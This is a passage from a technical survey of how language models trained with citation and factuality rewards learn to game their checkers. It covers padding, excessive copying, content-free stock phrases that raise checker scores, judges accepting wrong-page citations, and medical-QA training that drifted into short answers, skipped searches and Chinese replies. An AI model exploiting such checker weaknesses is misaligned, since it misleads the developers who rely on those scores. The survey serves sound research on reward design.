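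Fang and colleagues attribute this to copying from every part of the document. But their overlap figures cover the whole prompt, so they don't show whether the extra copying came from the evidence or from irrelevant text. The formula also gives credit each time the model repeats the same piece of evidence, which could lengthen the reasoning.

The penalty for irrelevant text solved the problem only in combination with the evidence reward. The smallest model averaged 72.0 on the shorter documents when trained with the penalty but no evidence reward, compared with 78.5 when trained for correctness alone. Fang and colleagues think that without the evidence reward, the penalty discouraged useful copying as well. A citation reward usually can't distinguish useful copying from irrelevant copying, because nobody has marked in advance which parts of the search results matter.

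Other researchers encourage copying. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, found that answers with more copied text tended to contain fewer statements that conflicted with their sources. They then trained a model to prefer answers that copy more. This may be a sensible trade-off if the main goal is to avoid unsupported statements. A support score would rise whether or not the developers wanted the copying, so they have to decide separately how much of it is acceptable.

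### Quotation as the aim

A model can copy openly by keeping its answer separate from the quotation that supports it. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model that does this. It writes a claim in its own words, then the title of a web page, then a quotation from that page. While it writes the quotation, the program allows only words that continue an exact passage from the page, so the model can't invent a quotation.

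An exact quotation may still not support the claim. When Menick and colleagues applied the same restriction to the original model with only a few examples in its prompt, people found 20.7% of its answers to ELI5 questions both plausible and supported. For GopherCite, they trained a reward model on human comparisons of answers and used it for reinforcement learning and for picking the best of several answers. The best version reached 66.9% on ELI5.

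Raters judged plausibility separately from support because a supported claim may not answer the question. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that wears its seeds on the outside, and quoted a page with almost the same sentence. The raters marked the answer as supported but not plausible.

An exact quotation can also mislead because of what it leaves out. Suppose a page says "Many people believe that frost turns leaves red, but a hard frost kills the leaves before the red pigment forms." A model could quote only "frost turns leaves red." GopherCite's raters and reward model are given the quotation and the page's title but not the rest of the page, so they couldn't detect the omission. A checker that reads the surrounding text could.

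Sometimes even checking the whole source page doesn't catch a false answer. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters accepted both answers as supported. Both questions come from TruthfulQA, a set designed to draw out false answers. People rated 59.3% of GopherCite's answers to that set as plausible and supported, but only 22.2% as truthful and informative.

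Menick and colleagues point out that the format encourages such answers, because the model has to quote something and few pages state that Red Bull doesn't make wings grow. They also warn about cherry-picking, where a model quotes a convincing study and ignores several others that failed to replicate it. The evidence against the claim is then on pages that the model didn't cite. They suggest using a second model to search for quotations that contradict the first one's claims.

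## Weak points in the checkers themselves

Padding, vagueness and copying can all raise a citation score even if every verdict of the checker is correct. Checkers also make mistakes, and training can exploit any mistake that recurs with a recognizable kind of text. Five kinds of weakness matter for citation rewards, shown here with invented examples from the answer about leaves:

| Weakness | Example |
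|---|---|
| Sensitivity to surface wording | The checker accepts "The green fades in autumn" but rejects "The green does not last through autumn", although passage A supports both. |
| Stock phrases | A remark that the document discusses leaves adds no fact, but the score goes up. |
| Word overlap taken for support | The checker accepts "The green pigment makes trees stop making chlorophyll in autumn" because passage A contains all the words. |
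| Long or truncated evidence | The checker reads only the first page of an article, and the sentence that contradicts the claim is on the fifth. |
| Sentences that never count | The scorer mistakes the uncited sentence about red pigments for a summary of the rest and leaves it out of the average. |

### Phrases that raise a score without adding a fact

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024), Ramprasad and Wallace tried to raise the scores of six checkers without improving the text. The checkers compare summaries with their source documents, which is similar to checking a sentence against the passage it cites. QuestEval generates questions and compares the answers, and SummaC-Conv uses an entailment model. UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained for this kind of scoring. The sixth is an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with a grading prompt.

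To find suitable phrases, Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs that were especially typical of the fifth of summaries each checker scored highest. Some of the most typical pairs only referred to the source document. The researchers turned these into an unfinished phrase that mentions the document but none of its content. They also wrote a sentence saying that the summary agrees with its source.

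When one of these strings replaced the whole summary, the scores from SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck rose by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a string to the end of a real summary raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the summary's factual errors. In one extreme case, MiniCheck's score for a claim that water has a "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49. The strings often changed scores more than replacing a small model's summaries with those of a much larger one, such as GPT-4.

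The search for these phrases resembles reinforcement learning because both start from outputs that scored well. But Ramprasad and Wallace didn't train a model on any of the scores, so their results don't show that training would lead a model to the same phrases.

The score from GPT-4o-mini hardly moved, but this judge sometimes relied on information from its training instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles that had been altered to support a false claim. In 3.1% of cases, it scored a true but unsupported claim above the false claim that the altered article supported. With unaltered articles, it scored an unsupported claim above a supported one in only 0.2% of cases. Used as a citation reward, such a judge might accept the true sentence about anthocyanins with almost any citation attached.

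These numbers describe checkers from 2024 and earlier. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested a newer, 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck and five other checkers. GPT-4o edited summaries in seven ways that should preserve their accuracy, such as paraphrasing or replacing words with synonyms. MiniCheck's scores barely changed under most of the edits. It still had trouble when an edit expressed the same fact with a negation, especially in summaries of legal judgments. Ramprasad and Wallace had seen this weakness in the older version too.

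A policy trained on such a checker could learn to avoid sentences like "the drug does not prevent strokes", which may be the ones a patient most needs. None of the seven edits was a phrase with no content, so the test doesn't show whether the newer MiniCheck still rewards such phrases.

### Evidence that is long, scattered or missing

Many entailment models are reliable only on short texts. The one used in *WebCiteS* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a collection of Chinese search questions with cited answers, became less accurate when its input was much longer than 512 tokens. A typical web page can easily exceed that, so scoring programs often give the checker extracts instead.

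Mujahid and colleagues examined how the choice of extract affects the score. For each sentence of a summary, their program finds the most similar sentences in the source, adds neighbouring sentences to each to form an extract, checks the summary sentence against every extract, and keeps the highest score. The table shows the original summaries' average scores for different numbers of neighbouring sentences on each side.

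| Checker and source | No neighbours | One on each side | Two on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, legal judgments | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| MiniCheck, legal judgments | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| AlignScore, science fiction stories | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| MiniCheck, science fiction stories | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| MiniCheck, computer science papers | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The summaries are the same in every column, yet AlignScore's average for the legal ones rises from 0.36 to 0.64. Nobody compared these scores with human judgments, so a higher score isn't necessarily more accurate. But experts wrote the story summaries, and an average of 0.19 is implausibly low for them. The score is probably low because the evidence for a sentence about a whole plot is spread over many pages, and no single extract contains enough of it. A policy rewarded in this way would score higher by restating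 individual sentences than by combining information from several places.

A checker that compares a claim with several extracts and keeps the highest score gives a false claim several chances to pass. If the checker has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the claim on each extract, and its errors are independent, ten extracts raise the chance to about 40%. The real increase is probably smaller, because a checker that judges one extract correctly is likely to judge similar ones correctly too.

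Incomplete evidence can be worse than none. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether four LLM judges could tell if a cited document was still in force or a newer one had replaced it. With a complete record of replacements, the judges made almost no mistakes. When the researchers removed some entries, the judges caught markedly fewer of the affected citations than they did with the documents' texts alone. This happened even when the record correctly stated only that it listed no replacement. Labelling the record as incomplete or unverified largely restored three judges' performance, but their false alarms also returned.

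### A matching topic mistaken for support

Recent LLM judges easily notice when a citation points to an unrelated source, but they are much worse at noticing when it points to the wrong part of the right source. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) altered real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs in controlled ways. Some altered citations pointed to a different case. Others named the right case but gave the wrong page, and the LLM judge received the text of that page.

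Fourteen judge configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case. When a citation pointed to the wrong page, they caught only 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. In one example, a court opinion quotes a rule about reading statements in context, but the substituted page describes competition between casinos in Atlantic City. OpenAI's GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page explicitly stated the rule.

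About two thirds of the explanations for GPT-5's missed errors contained invented supporting text. When a missed citation included a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time. An ordinary text search could have caught most of those.

Verma then wrote a stricter prompt that told the judges to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it covered the right topic. The table gives percentages for court opinions.

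| Judge | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations rejected | Wrong pages caught, stricter prompt | Valid citations rejected, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4 | 11.2 | 66.2 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8 | 13.1 | 73.2 | 19.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5 | 4.1 | 51.5 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2 | 11.9 | 77.9 | 36.4 |

Verma concludes that the stricter prompt makes judges more sceptical of all citations, not more selective. But training depends on how often wrong citations pass relative to valid ones, because a bad kind of claim becomes dominant under repeated selection only if it passes more often than supported claims do. With the ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 accepts 63.5% of wrong pages and 95.9% of valid citations, a ratio of 0.66. The stricter prompt lowers this to 0.51. On court opinions, the ratio is below 1 for all fourteen configurations, and the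 stricter prompt lowers it for every one. By this measure, the stricter prompt would make a better reward even though it rejects more valid citations.

The ratios are averages over citations whose page numbers a program changed, and a policy might find particular kinds of wrong citation that pass far more often than the average. The detection rates may also be slightly too low, because some of the substituted pages may support the claim by chance. Three legal analysts agreed with the labels in 84% to 88% of cases.

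Simply choosing a stricter checker isn't a reliable remedy, as figures from *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* suggest. The paper compared five checkers on 208 scientific claims that people had labelled. Three of them were:

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore, a 3-billion-parameter model trained for attribution | 90% | 54% |
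| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| DeBERTa entailment model | 25% | 97% |

These three differed mainly in the cutoff they used to turn a score into a yes-or-no verdict. The researchers found that the three sets of continuous scores separated supported from unsupported claims about equally well. On the same answers from research agents, the share of citations marked unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18% across the five checkers.

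The entailment model accepts only 3% of unsupported claims, which makes it seem the safest of the three checkers, but it also rejects three quarters of supported claims. If a language model found a kind of unsupported claim that the checker accepted half the time, those claims would pass twice as often as supported ones.

### Sentences that escape the count

Some sentences don't need a citation. *WebCiteS* gives the example of an answer about bitter papayas whose opening sentence said only that there were several possible reasons. ALCE counts such sentences as unsupported if they have no citation, but *WebCiteS* excuses an uncited sentence if the rest of the answer entails it. This change raised the precision of the citations its checker would assign, measured against those chosen by people, from 77.7% to 81.7%.

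A simple version of this rule has a loophole, which Deng and colleagues point out in a footnote. If an answer contains two uncited sentences that entail each other, each excuses the other and neither counts. Suppose that the answer about leaves repeats its uncited third sentence in different words:

| Rule | Sentences counted | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Count every sentence | 4 | 1/2 |
| Excuse an uncited sentence if any other sentences entail it | 2 | 1 |
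| Excuse an uncited sentence only if cited sentences entail it | 4 | 1/2 |

*WebCiteS* uses the last rule as its fix. Only sentences with citations can excuse others, so repeating an uncited claim no longer helps. A smaller gap remains because the citation on the excusing sentence doesn't have to be good. If an answer makes a false claim with a bad citation and then repeats it three times without a citation, the error counts only once.

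Deng and colleagues describe the loophole as a possibility and don't report a model that used it. Other scoring rules also have to decide which sentences to leave out. Under Shao and colleagues' reward, an uncited claim gets the full score if the judge wrongly classifies it as common knowledge.

### A competition entry designed around its scorer

People can also study a scorer and design answers to suit it. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at CheckThat! 2026*, describe an entry of this kind to CheckThat!, a series of competitions in automatic fact-checking. Each system received a claim, a verdict on it and a set of web pages, and had to write a fact-checking article with citations. The final score was the average of four numbers:

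- **Similarity to a human article:** An entailment model compares blocks of three sentences from the two articles in both directions.
- **Citation recall:** A very small LLM judge, Llama-3.2 with 1 billion parameters, decides whether the cited text supports each cited sentence.
- **Citation precision:** This equals recall if every sentence cites one page, but can be lower if a sentence cites several and some of them fail.
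- **Pages cited:** This is the share of the supplied web pages that the article cites at least once.

The entry uses a program that fills in a template instead of writing with a language model. The template has an opening sentence, one sentence copied from each page and a closing sentence. The program introduces each copied sentence with "According to" and the name of the website. It first tests the sentence with the competition's judge, using the same prompt, and tries another from that page if the judge rejects it.

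Each part of this design helps the citation score. Citing one page per sentence means that a second, weaker page can't lower precision. Short, literal statements contain few details that the judge could fail to find in the page. When Galat and Rizoiu added the fact-checker's name to the cited sentences, citation recall and precision fell by 0.037, because the cited page didn't mention who had reviewed the claim. Since every page gets a sentence, the article cites nearly all of them.

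The entry came second of eleven:

| | Winner | UTS entry | Organisers' baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a human article | 0.278 | 0.341 | 0.298 |
| Citation precision | 0.671 | 0.299 | 0.223 |
| Citation recall | 0.671 | 0.299 | 0.240 |
| Pages cited | 0.563 | 0.996 | 0.329 |
| Final score | 0.546 | 0.484 | 0.272 |

About half of the entry's total came from citing almost every page, which a template does automatically. Galat and Rizoiu suspect that the winner left out citations the judge was likely to reject, but they didn't test this.

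Copied text gets surprisingly low citation scores. Galat and Rizoiu's simplest template only copied sentences, and its recall was 0.335 on the scorer available during the competition, even though they call the judge generous towards short literal statements. A page supports its own sentences, so most of these failures were probably errors by the judge or by the program that reads the citations. Fitting the sentences to the judge raised recall to 0.389, but recall dropped to 0.299 after the organisers corrected the citation-reading program.

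Articles drafted by language models scored lower than the template's in tests on 29 and 50 claims. Galat and Rizoiu concede that the lower scores are little evidence of lower quality. Their template doesn't produce the fluent, long articles that fact-checking journalism needs, and they consider drafting by language models more relevant for that purpose.

People designed this entry, so it isn't an example of a model learning to game a reward. But the program used verdicts to choose its sentences, and a citation reward supplies the same information in training.

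### Weaknesses that have grown during training

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run that collapsed into stock phrases. The reward came from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that judged correctness, not citations, by comparing each answer with a reference solution. The policy ended up writing only short openings that announced a solution, and no reasoning, yet the judge kept rewarding them. The researchers then found that some judges accept even a single punctuation mark as a correct answer.

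*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models to imitate human conversation, with rewards from a Qwen judge with 3 billion parameters. The trained models wrote overlong replies, reaffirmed details for no reason and repeated recent turns word for word. These habits worked less well when Claude Opus 4.5 judged the replies. That is some evidence for using a stronger judge, but the researchers never trained the models against Claude, so the models had no chance to learn its weak points.

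Surface features can also become more common during training, like the ellipses that spread through the translations in the experiment by Pang and colleagues. Truncated evidence and language switching have caused problems in the training of medical models. The other weaknesses are trouble with negation, accepting related pages as support, and letting uncited sentences exempt each other from needing a citation. The evidence for these comes only from fixed tests or from the scoring formula.

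Whether a policy learns to exploit a weakness also depends on how often it encounters it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measures how often LLM judges accept various kinds of empty answer, then trains policies against the same judges. The researchers first taught the policy to write a given kind of empty answer about 4% of the time. If the judge accepts 10% of those answers, about one per training step earns a reward, or 300 over the whole run. When a judge had a deliberately built-in flaw, the policy had exploited it after roughly 300 rewards.

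These figures imply about 250 answers per step and 75,000 in total. A phrase that the judge accepts half the time, but that the policy writes only once in 100,000 answers, would probably never earn a reward. Gaming is therefore more likely to start with citations to a related but wrong passage, which ordinary models already produce, than with odd phrases.

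## How closing one loophole opens another

When developers notice that a model is gaming its reward, they usually add a penalty or a bonus to discourage that habit. The rest of the reward stays the same, so training may settle on another habit that scores just as well. This happened several times in a study of medical question answering, starting with very short answers and ending with answers in Chinese.

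### Four checkers in one reward

Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, to search a collection of medical texts and then answer a question. The answers contain no citations. But a checker splits each answer into claims and compares them with the passages the model retrieved, much as it would for a citation reward. The reward is

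base × (1 + support term) + format penalty.

- **Base:** A number from 0 to 1 that combines exact match with a reference answer, word overlap with it, and answer length.
- **Support term:** Each claim counts +1 if the passages support it, 0 if they do neither (a "neutral" verdict) and −1.5 if they contradict it. The program multiplies each value by the checker's confidence and takes the average over all claims.
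- **Format penalty:** The model loses 0.5 if it doesn't mark its final answer correctly and 0.3 if the answer is shorter than 50 characters.

Suppose an answer makes three claims. The checker supports one with confidence 0.9, is neutral on another, and contradicts the last with confidence 0.8. The support term is (0.9 + 0 − 1.2) / 3 = −0.1, so the answer loses a tenth of its base reward. Without the contradicted claim, the term would be 0.45 and the answer would gain almost half. Because the formula multiplies the base reward, good support can't make up for a worthless answer.

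Ji and colleagues kept this formula and tried four checkers in it. They measured answer quality with BERTScore, which uses a language model to estimate how similar each answer is in meaning to a reference written by physicians. The untrained model scored 0.538.

| Checker | How it reaches a verdict | Support rate | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron | A medical language model with 8 billion parameters; the program picks the verdict that it finds most probable | 0% | 0.599 |
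| Classifier | A small entailment model trained on pairs of clinical sentences | 54.0% | 0.600 |
| Hybrid | GPT-4o-mini splits the answer into claims and Meditron labels them | 75.8% | 0.565 |
| GPT-4o-mini | It splits the answer and labels the claims itself | 86.1% | 0.591 |

### A checker that gave no signal

Meditron labelled 97% to 99% of claims as neutral. The support term was therefore close to 0 for every rollout, so the model learned only from the rest of the reward. Ji and colleagues call this signal collapse. An accuracy test wouldn't have predicted it, since a version of Meditron trained for this task had reached 81.2%.

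They traced the collapse to three causes by changing one part of the system at a time:

| Change (each added to the ones above) | Support rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Give the checker 768 tokens of evidence instead of 256 | 35.7% |
| Let GPT-4o-mini split the answer into claims | 37.5% |
| Let GPT-4o-mini label the claims too | 65.6% to 77.5% |

The 256-token limit left the checker with only one or two sentences of the retrieved text, so it often had no evidence to judge from. The original program also treated every sentence as one claim, so a sentence with two facts can fail if the evidence covers only one. The last step suggests that Meditron tended towards neutral even with better inputs.

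Ji and colleagues attribute the collapse to how the program reads verdicts from Meditron's probabilities, because the classifier didn't collapse on the same claims and evidence. That can't be the whole explanation, since the hybrid checker reads verdicts the same way and still rated 75.8% of claims as supported. The paper is also inconsistent about the evidence limit, because an appendix lists a model trained with the longer evidence whose support rate was still 0%.

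Developers can spot this kind of failure early, whatever its exact cause, by checking whether nearly all the verdicts on the answers of the model being trained are the same.

### Short answers, no searches and Chinese

GPT-4o-mini gave a much stronger signal, partly because its prompt penalized neutral verdicts. But the average answer shrank from 394 characters to 130. When asked whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease, the model replied in one sentence that it may not, but that the patient should avoid eating them. The checker found one claim and judged it supported, but the patient got no explanation.

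Ji and colleagues then added repairs one after another:

| Repair | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Format penalty | The average length recovered to 216 characters, but 98% of samples made no search. |
| Bonus of 0.1 for searching | The model searched in 96.6% of samples, but the average length fell to 141 characters. |
| Limits on searches, checks and turns, set by the question's estimated difficulty | 64.4% of answers were in Chinese, although the training data were in English. |
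| An instruction to respond in English, followed by retraining | The Chinese answers disappeared. |

The reward doesn't clearly explain why the model stopped searching. In one test, Ji and colleagues counted support as 0 when the model hadn't retrieved anything. If training did the same, the model avoided contradictions by skipping the search but also lost the chance to double its reward.

They attribute the Chinese answers to the checker's English prompt, which they think made the checker less likely to find a contradiction. This is a guess, because they don't report how the checker graded Chinese answers. A Chinese answer would share almost no words with an English reference, but that would lower the base reward only slightly because word overlap contributes little to it.

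Ji and colleagues describe the sequence as a cascade in which each repair exposes the next shortcut. But in one of their training runs, which used the GPT-4o-mini checker and no repairs, answers became shorter at about step 60, searches declined at about step 110, and text in other languages appeared at about step 140. The later habits may therefore have been developing anyway, and the repairs may only have made them easier to notice.

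### Was the strong signal to blame?

Ji and colleagues conclude that a moderate signal trains a better model than a strong one. With the classifier as the checker, the support rate was 54.0% and the BERTScore was 0.600. With GPT-4o-mini, they were 86.1% and 0.591. But the researchers trained only one model per setting, and they acknowledge that a BERTScore gap of 0.009 could plausibly be noise. Two other runs suggest how large the noise is. The checker had no influence on the reward in either run, once because Meditron had collapsed and once because the researchers had set the weight of the support term to zero. The resulting models scored 0.605 and 0.576. They saw different feedback from their checkers while writing, but a gap of 0.029 between models trained on such similar rewards makes the 0.009 gap hard to interpret.

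The model trained with the collapsed Meditron checker also works as a control, because it had no support reward. Its BERTScore of 0.599 is practically the same as that of the model trained with the classifier, so the comparison is not evidence that a moderate signal improved the answers.

The ranking also depends on the weight of the support term, which multiplies the term in the formula and is 1 in the main experiments:

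| Weight of the support term | BERTScore, classifier | BERTScore, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.531 | 0.547 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.591 |
| 2 | 0.545 | 0.584 |

GPT-4o-mini does better at both other weights. Ji and colleagues had predicted that its results would get steadily worse as the weight increased and that the classifier's would stay stable, but neither happened.

The support rates are also hard to compare because it is unclear which model graded them. The notes to the results imply that each checker graded the model it had trained, but according to the limitations section, GPT-4o-mini did the grading. If each checker graded its own model, 54.0% and 86.1% are on different scales. If GPT-4o-mini graded them all, training with the classifier made support much worse than the 80.1% reached by the model without a working support reward.

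A strong signal didn't always produce the shortcuts. When Ji and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, with the same classifier, the support rate was 85.3%, but the model kept to the required format and its answers were about as good. After seeing this result, they suggested that a smaller model may be able to reach fewer shortcuts. The fully repaired version of Qwen2.5-7B, which still used the GPT-4o-mini checker, is another counterexample. It reached a BERTScore of 0.601, which matches the classifier. The main text gives its support rate as 100%, though a table that seems to describe the same version gives 88.2%.

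Some evidence favours the classifier. Its training curves stayed stable, while the shortcuts with GPT-4o-mini appeared within 140 steps. The GPT-4o-mini run was longer than most (377 steps, compared with 150 to 200), but the shortcuts began too early for the extra training to explain them. The classifier also scored higher on word overlap with the references (0.215, compared with 0.184), although this measure penalizes short answers. With another model, Llama-3.1-8B, the BERTScore was 0.437 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.521 with the classifier. That gap is large, but the reported support rate for the GPT-4o-mini run was 0%, so the comparison can't show the effect of a strong signal.

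The design of the base reward offers a simpler explanation for the short answers. Exact match makes up 58% of the base reward, but it is almost impossible to achieve when the references are longer than 500 characters. That leaves word overlap (25%) and length (17%). The length part reaches its maximum at 80 characters, so a 400-character answer earns no more from it than an 80-character one.

| | Long answer | Short answer |
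|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the reference | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Base reward | 0.214 | 0.192 |
| Claims | 3 supported, 1 neutral | 1 supported |
| Total reward, with full confidence | 0.375 | 0.383 |

In this invented example, the short answer scores higher although it covers much less. A base reward that measured coverage could have favoured the long answer, even with the same checker. GPT-4o-mini's prompt may have added to the problem by turning some neutral verdicts into contradictions, which would have made every additional claim riskier. To isolate the effect of signal strength, the researchers would have to vary it within one checker, for example by changing only how the prompt handles neutral verdicts, and repeat each run with several seeds.

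### When a repair itself causes the damage

Clearer evidence that a repair can do harm comes from a model trained to please human readers, with no citations involved. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer. Such reward models often favour long answers, so the team subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. They trained with two penalty sizes and with no penalty, using four random seeds for each setting.

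| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Correct answers on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence that the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well its confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model less accurate and more confident. Models trained without the penalty were about as accurate and confident as the original model, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, didn't change, so a test of that kind would not have revealed the problem.

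Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where a repair reduces one bias and training then exploits another that is correlated with it. A length penalty, for example, rewards a model for dropping its hedges, because hedges make an answer longer and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. In cited answers, this could produce claims that are stronger than their sources support.

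Their interpretation doesn't fully account for the numbers. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, so most of the overconfidence comes from more wrong answers. The model may have made more mistakes because it wrote less before answering.

The team also proved that tests on a fixed collection of answers can't show whether a repair worked, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. Training moves the model towards answers that may be rare in the collection, and which answers those are depends on the starting model. The proof uses four starting models with identical test results and shows that the same repair has a different outcome for each.

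To tell the outcomes apart, developers have to compare a model trained with the repaired reward to one trained with the original reward. They need to measure both the quality of the answers and any other biases:

| | Other biases stay the same | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rises | Successful repair | Successful repair with a side effect |
| Quality stays the same | No useful effect | Substitution |
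| Quality falls | Overcorrection | Substitution |

A published method for removing length bias shows why fixed tests can mislead. When Lamparth and colleagues applied the method to five reward models, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers to a general test. But among answers to the same question, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so this is the preference that would matter in training.

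None of 30 published works on reducing reward bias reported enough to show that the repair had worked without side effects. Twelve found that the model's answers improved, but they measured too few other biases. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each repair on at least two starting models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) along with correctness. Even these tests can't rule out biases that nobody measured.

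### Criteria that change during training

Developers can also have a language model look for new problems while training is under way. Shao and colleagues did this for DR Tulu, an open deep research model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several universities. Their "evolving rubrics" work as follows:

1. Before training, a program searches for each question, and a language model uses the results to write a list of criteria for a good answer. These criteria stay in use throughout.
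2. At each training step, the policy writes eight answers to a question. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reads all eight together with their search results and the existing criteria, then writes up to five new criteria. Positive ones describe strengths that the list doesn't yet cover, and negative ones describe faults.
3. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, gives each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion. The weighted total is the rubric reward, which training uses together with the citation reward and smaller rewards for format and searching.
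4. The program discards any new criterion on which all eight answers scored the same. Of the rest, it keeps the five whose scores vary most.

GPT-4.1 doesn't need to be better at research than the model being trained, because it can compare eight attempts and use everything their searches found. Shao and colleagues later replaced both OpenAI models with Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from. After 1,000 steps, the average score on four tests of long answers was 58.3, versus 59.6 with the OpenAI models and 53.9 before reinforcement learning.

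Searching also makes the criteria more specific. A language model without search results tends to write criteria like "the response should discuss benchmarks", which an answer can meet by mentioning the topic or inventing details. With search results, it more often names the benchmarks that the answer should include. The share of criteria that state a specific fact was 22% without search, 56% for the initial criteria with search, and 52% for the evolving ones.

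Because the program discards criteria that score every answer the same, the method can respond to a habit while it is spreading, but not once every answer has it. Suppose that two of the eight answers copy long passages from their sources. A criterion against copying separates them from the other six, with a standard deviation of 0.43, and probably survives. If all eight copy, the standard deviation is 0 and the program discards the criterion. GPT-4.1 is also instructed to leave out criteria that apply equally to every answer. A criterion disappears after the habit has died out too, so if the habit returns, GPT-4.1 has to notice it again.

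Shao and colleagues did not track copying during training; the only unwanted habit they tracked was adding irrelevant Python code to answers, a known quirk of Qwen models. They trained Qwen3-8B without search tools on a single request for a survey of research on retrieval-augmented generation (writing answers from retrieved documents). The only initial criterion was that the answer should mention the first paper on the subject. With evolving rubrics, GPT-4.1 wrote criteria against the code, which became less common than in a run with the initial criterion alone. This shows that the method can find a fault nobody had anticipated. But the experiment used only one question and a deliberately weak starting criterion, and the code had nothing to do with citations.

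In the main training run, citations and content improved together. The last three rows of the table come from a test on scientific literature:

| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average over four tests | 53.9 | 65.6 |
| Citation precision | 65.3 | 90.5 |
| Citation recall | 51.6 | 71.6 |
| Score on the test's content criteria | 81.4 | 92.4 |

GPT-4.1-mini supplied the rewards, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the literature test, so the gains don't depend on one judge's preferences. The two LLM judges may still share some weaknesses. The content score was also higher, so the model probably didn't improve its citations just by leaving out difficult material.

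Evolving rubrics account for only a small part of this improvement. A model trained with the initial criteria alone scored at most 2 points lower on average, though the gap widened as training went on. Shao and colleagues don't report repeated runs for this comparison. *EvoRubric* (2026), a later paper on adding criteria during training, reports standard deviations of about 0.3 to 1.4 points on individual tests across three training seeds. If DR Tulu's results vary by a similar amount, a gain of 2 points is probably real but not certain.

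The method also reacts only after a problem has appeared. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes this objection to all criteria that evolve during training. It instead simulates how a policy might game a list of criteria so that developers can fix the list beforehand. *EvoRubrics* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for updating their criteria too slowly, often only once per pass through the training data. DR Tulu largely avoids this problem by writing new criteria at every step.

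When Shao and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning on example answers, reinforcement learning produced a higher training reward but much worse test results. They suggest that the model may have adapted to GPT-4.1-mini's preferences, or that the tests measured things their criteria didn't cover. But among runs from the same starting model, reward and test results usually rose together.

The evolving rubrics also did not keep the citations good by themselves. Shao and colleagues switched off the citation reward after 650 steps because it had stopped improving and the calls to the judge slowed training. This did no harm at first. In a comparison up to step 1,300, the model trained without the citation reward averaged 61.2 over four tests, and the one trained with it averaged 60.6. But citation performance dropped later in the main run, and the team switched the reward back on from step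 3,350 until training ended at step 4,000.

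## Rewarding coverage and correctness together with support

DR Tulu's training combined its citation reward with rewards for content, format and searching. When a reward has several parts, the rule for combining them determines which answer scores highest if the parts rank the answers differently. Suppose there are three answers to the same question. Answer A has a support rate of 0.8 and a coverage of 0.8. Answer B is a single trivial claim, with a support rate of 1.0 and a coverage of 0.1. Answer C stops halfway, with a support rate of 1.0 and a coverage of 0.5.

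| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Sum with a weight of 0.8 on support | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| F1 score | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Gate: support counts only if coverage is at least 0.5 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.00 |

### Sums, products and gates

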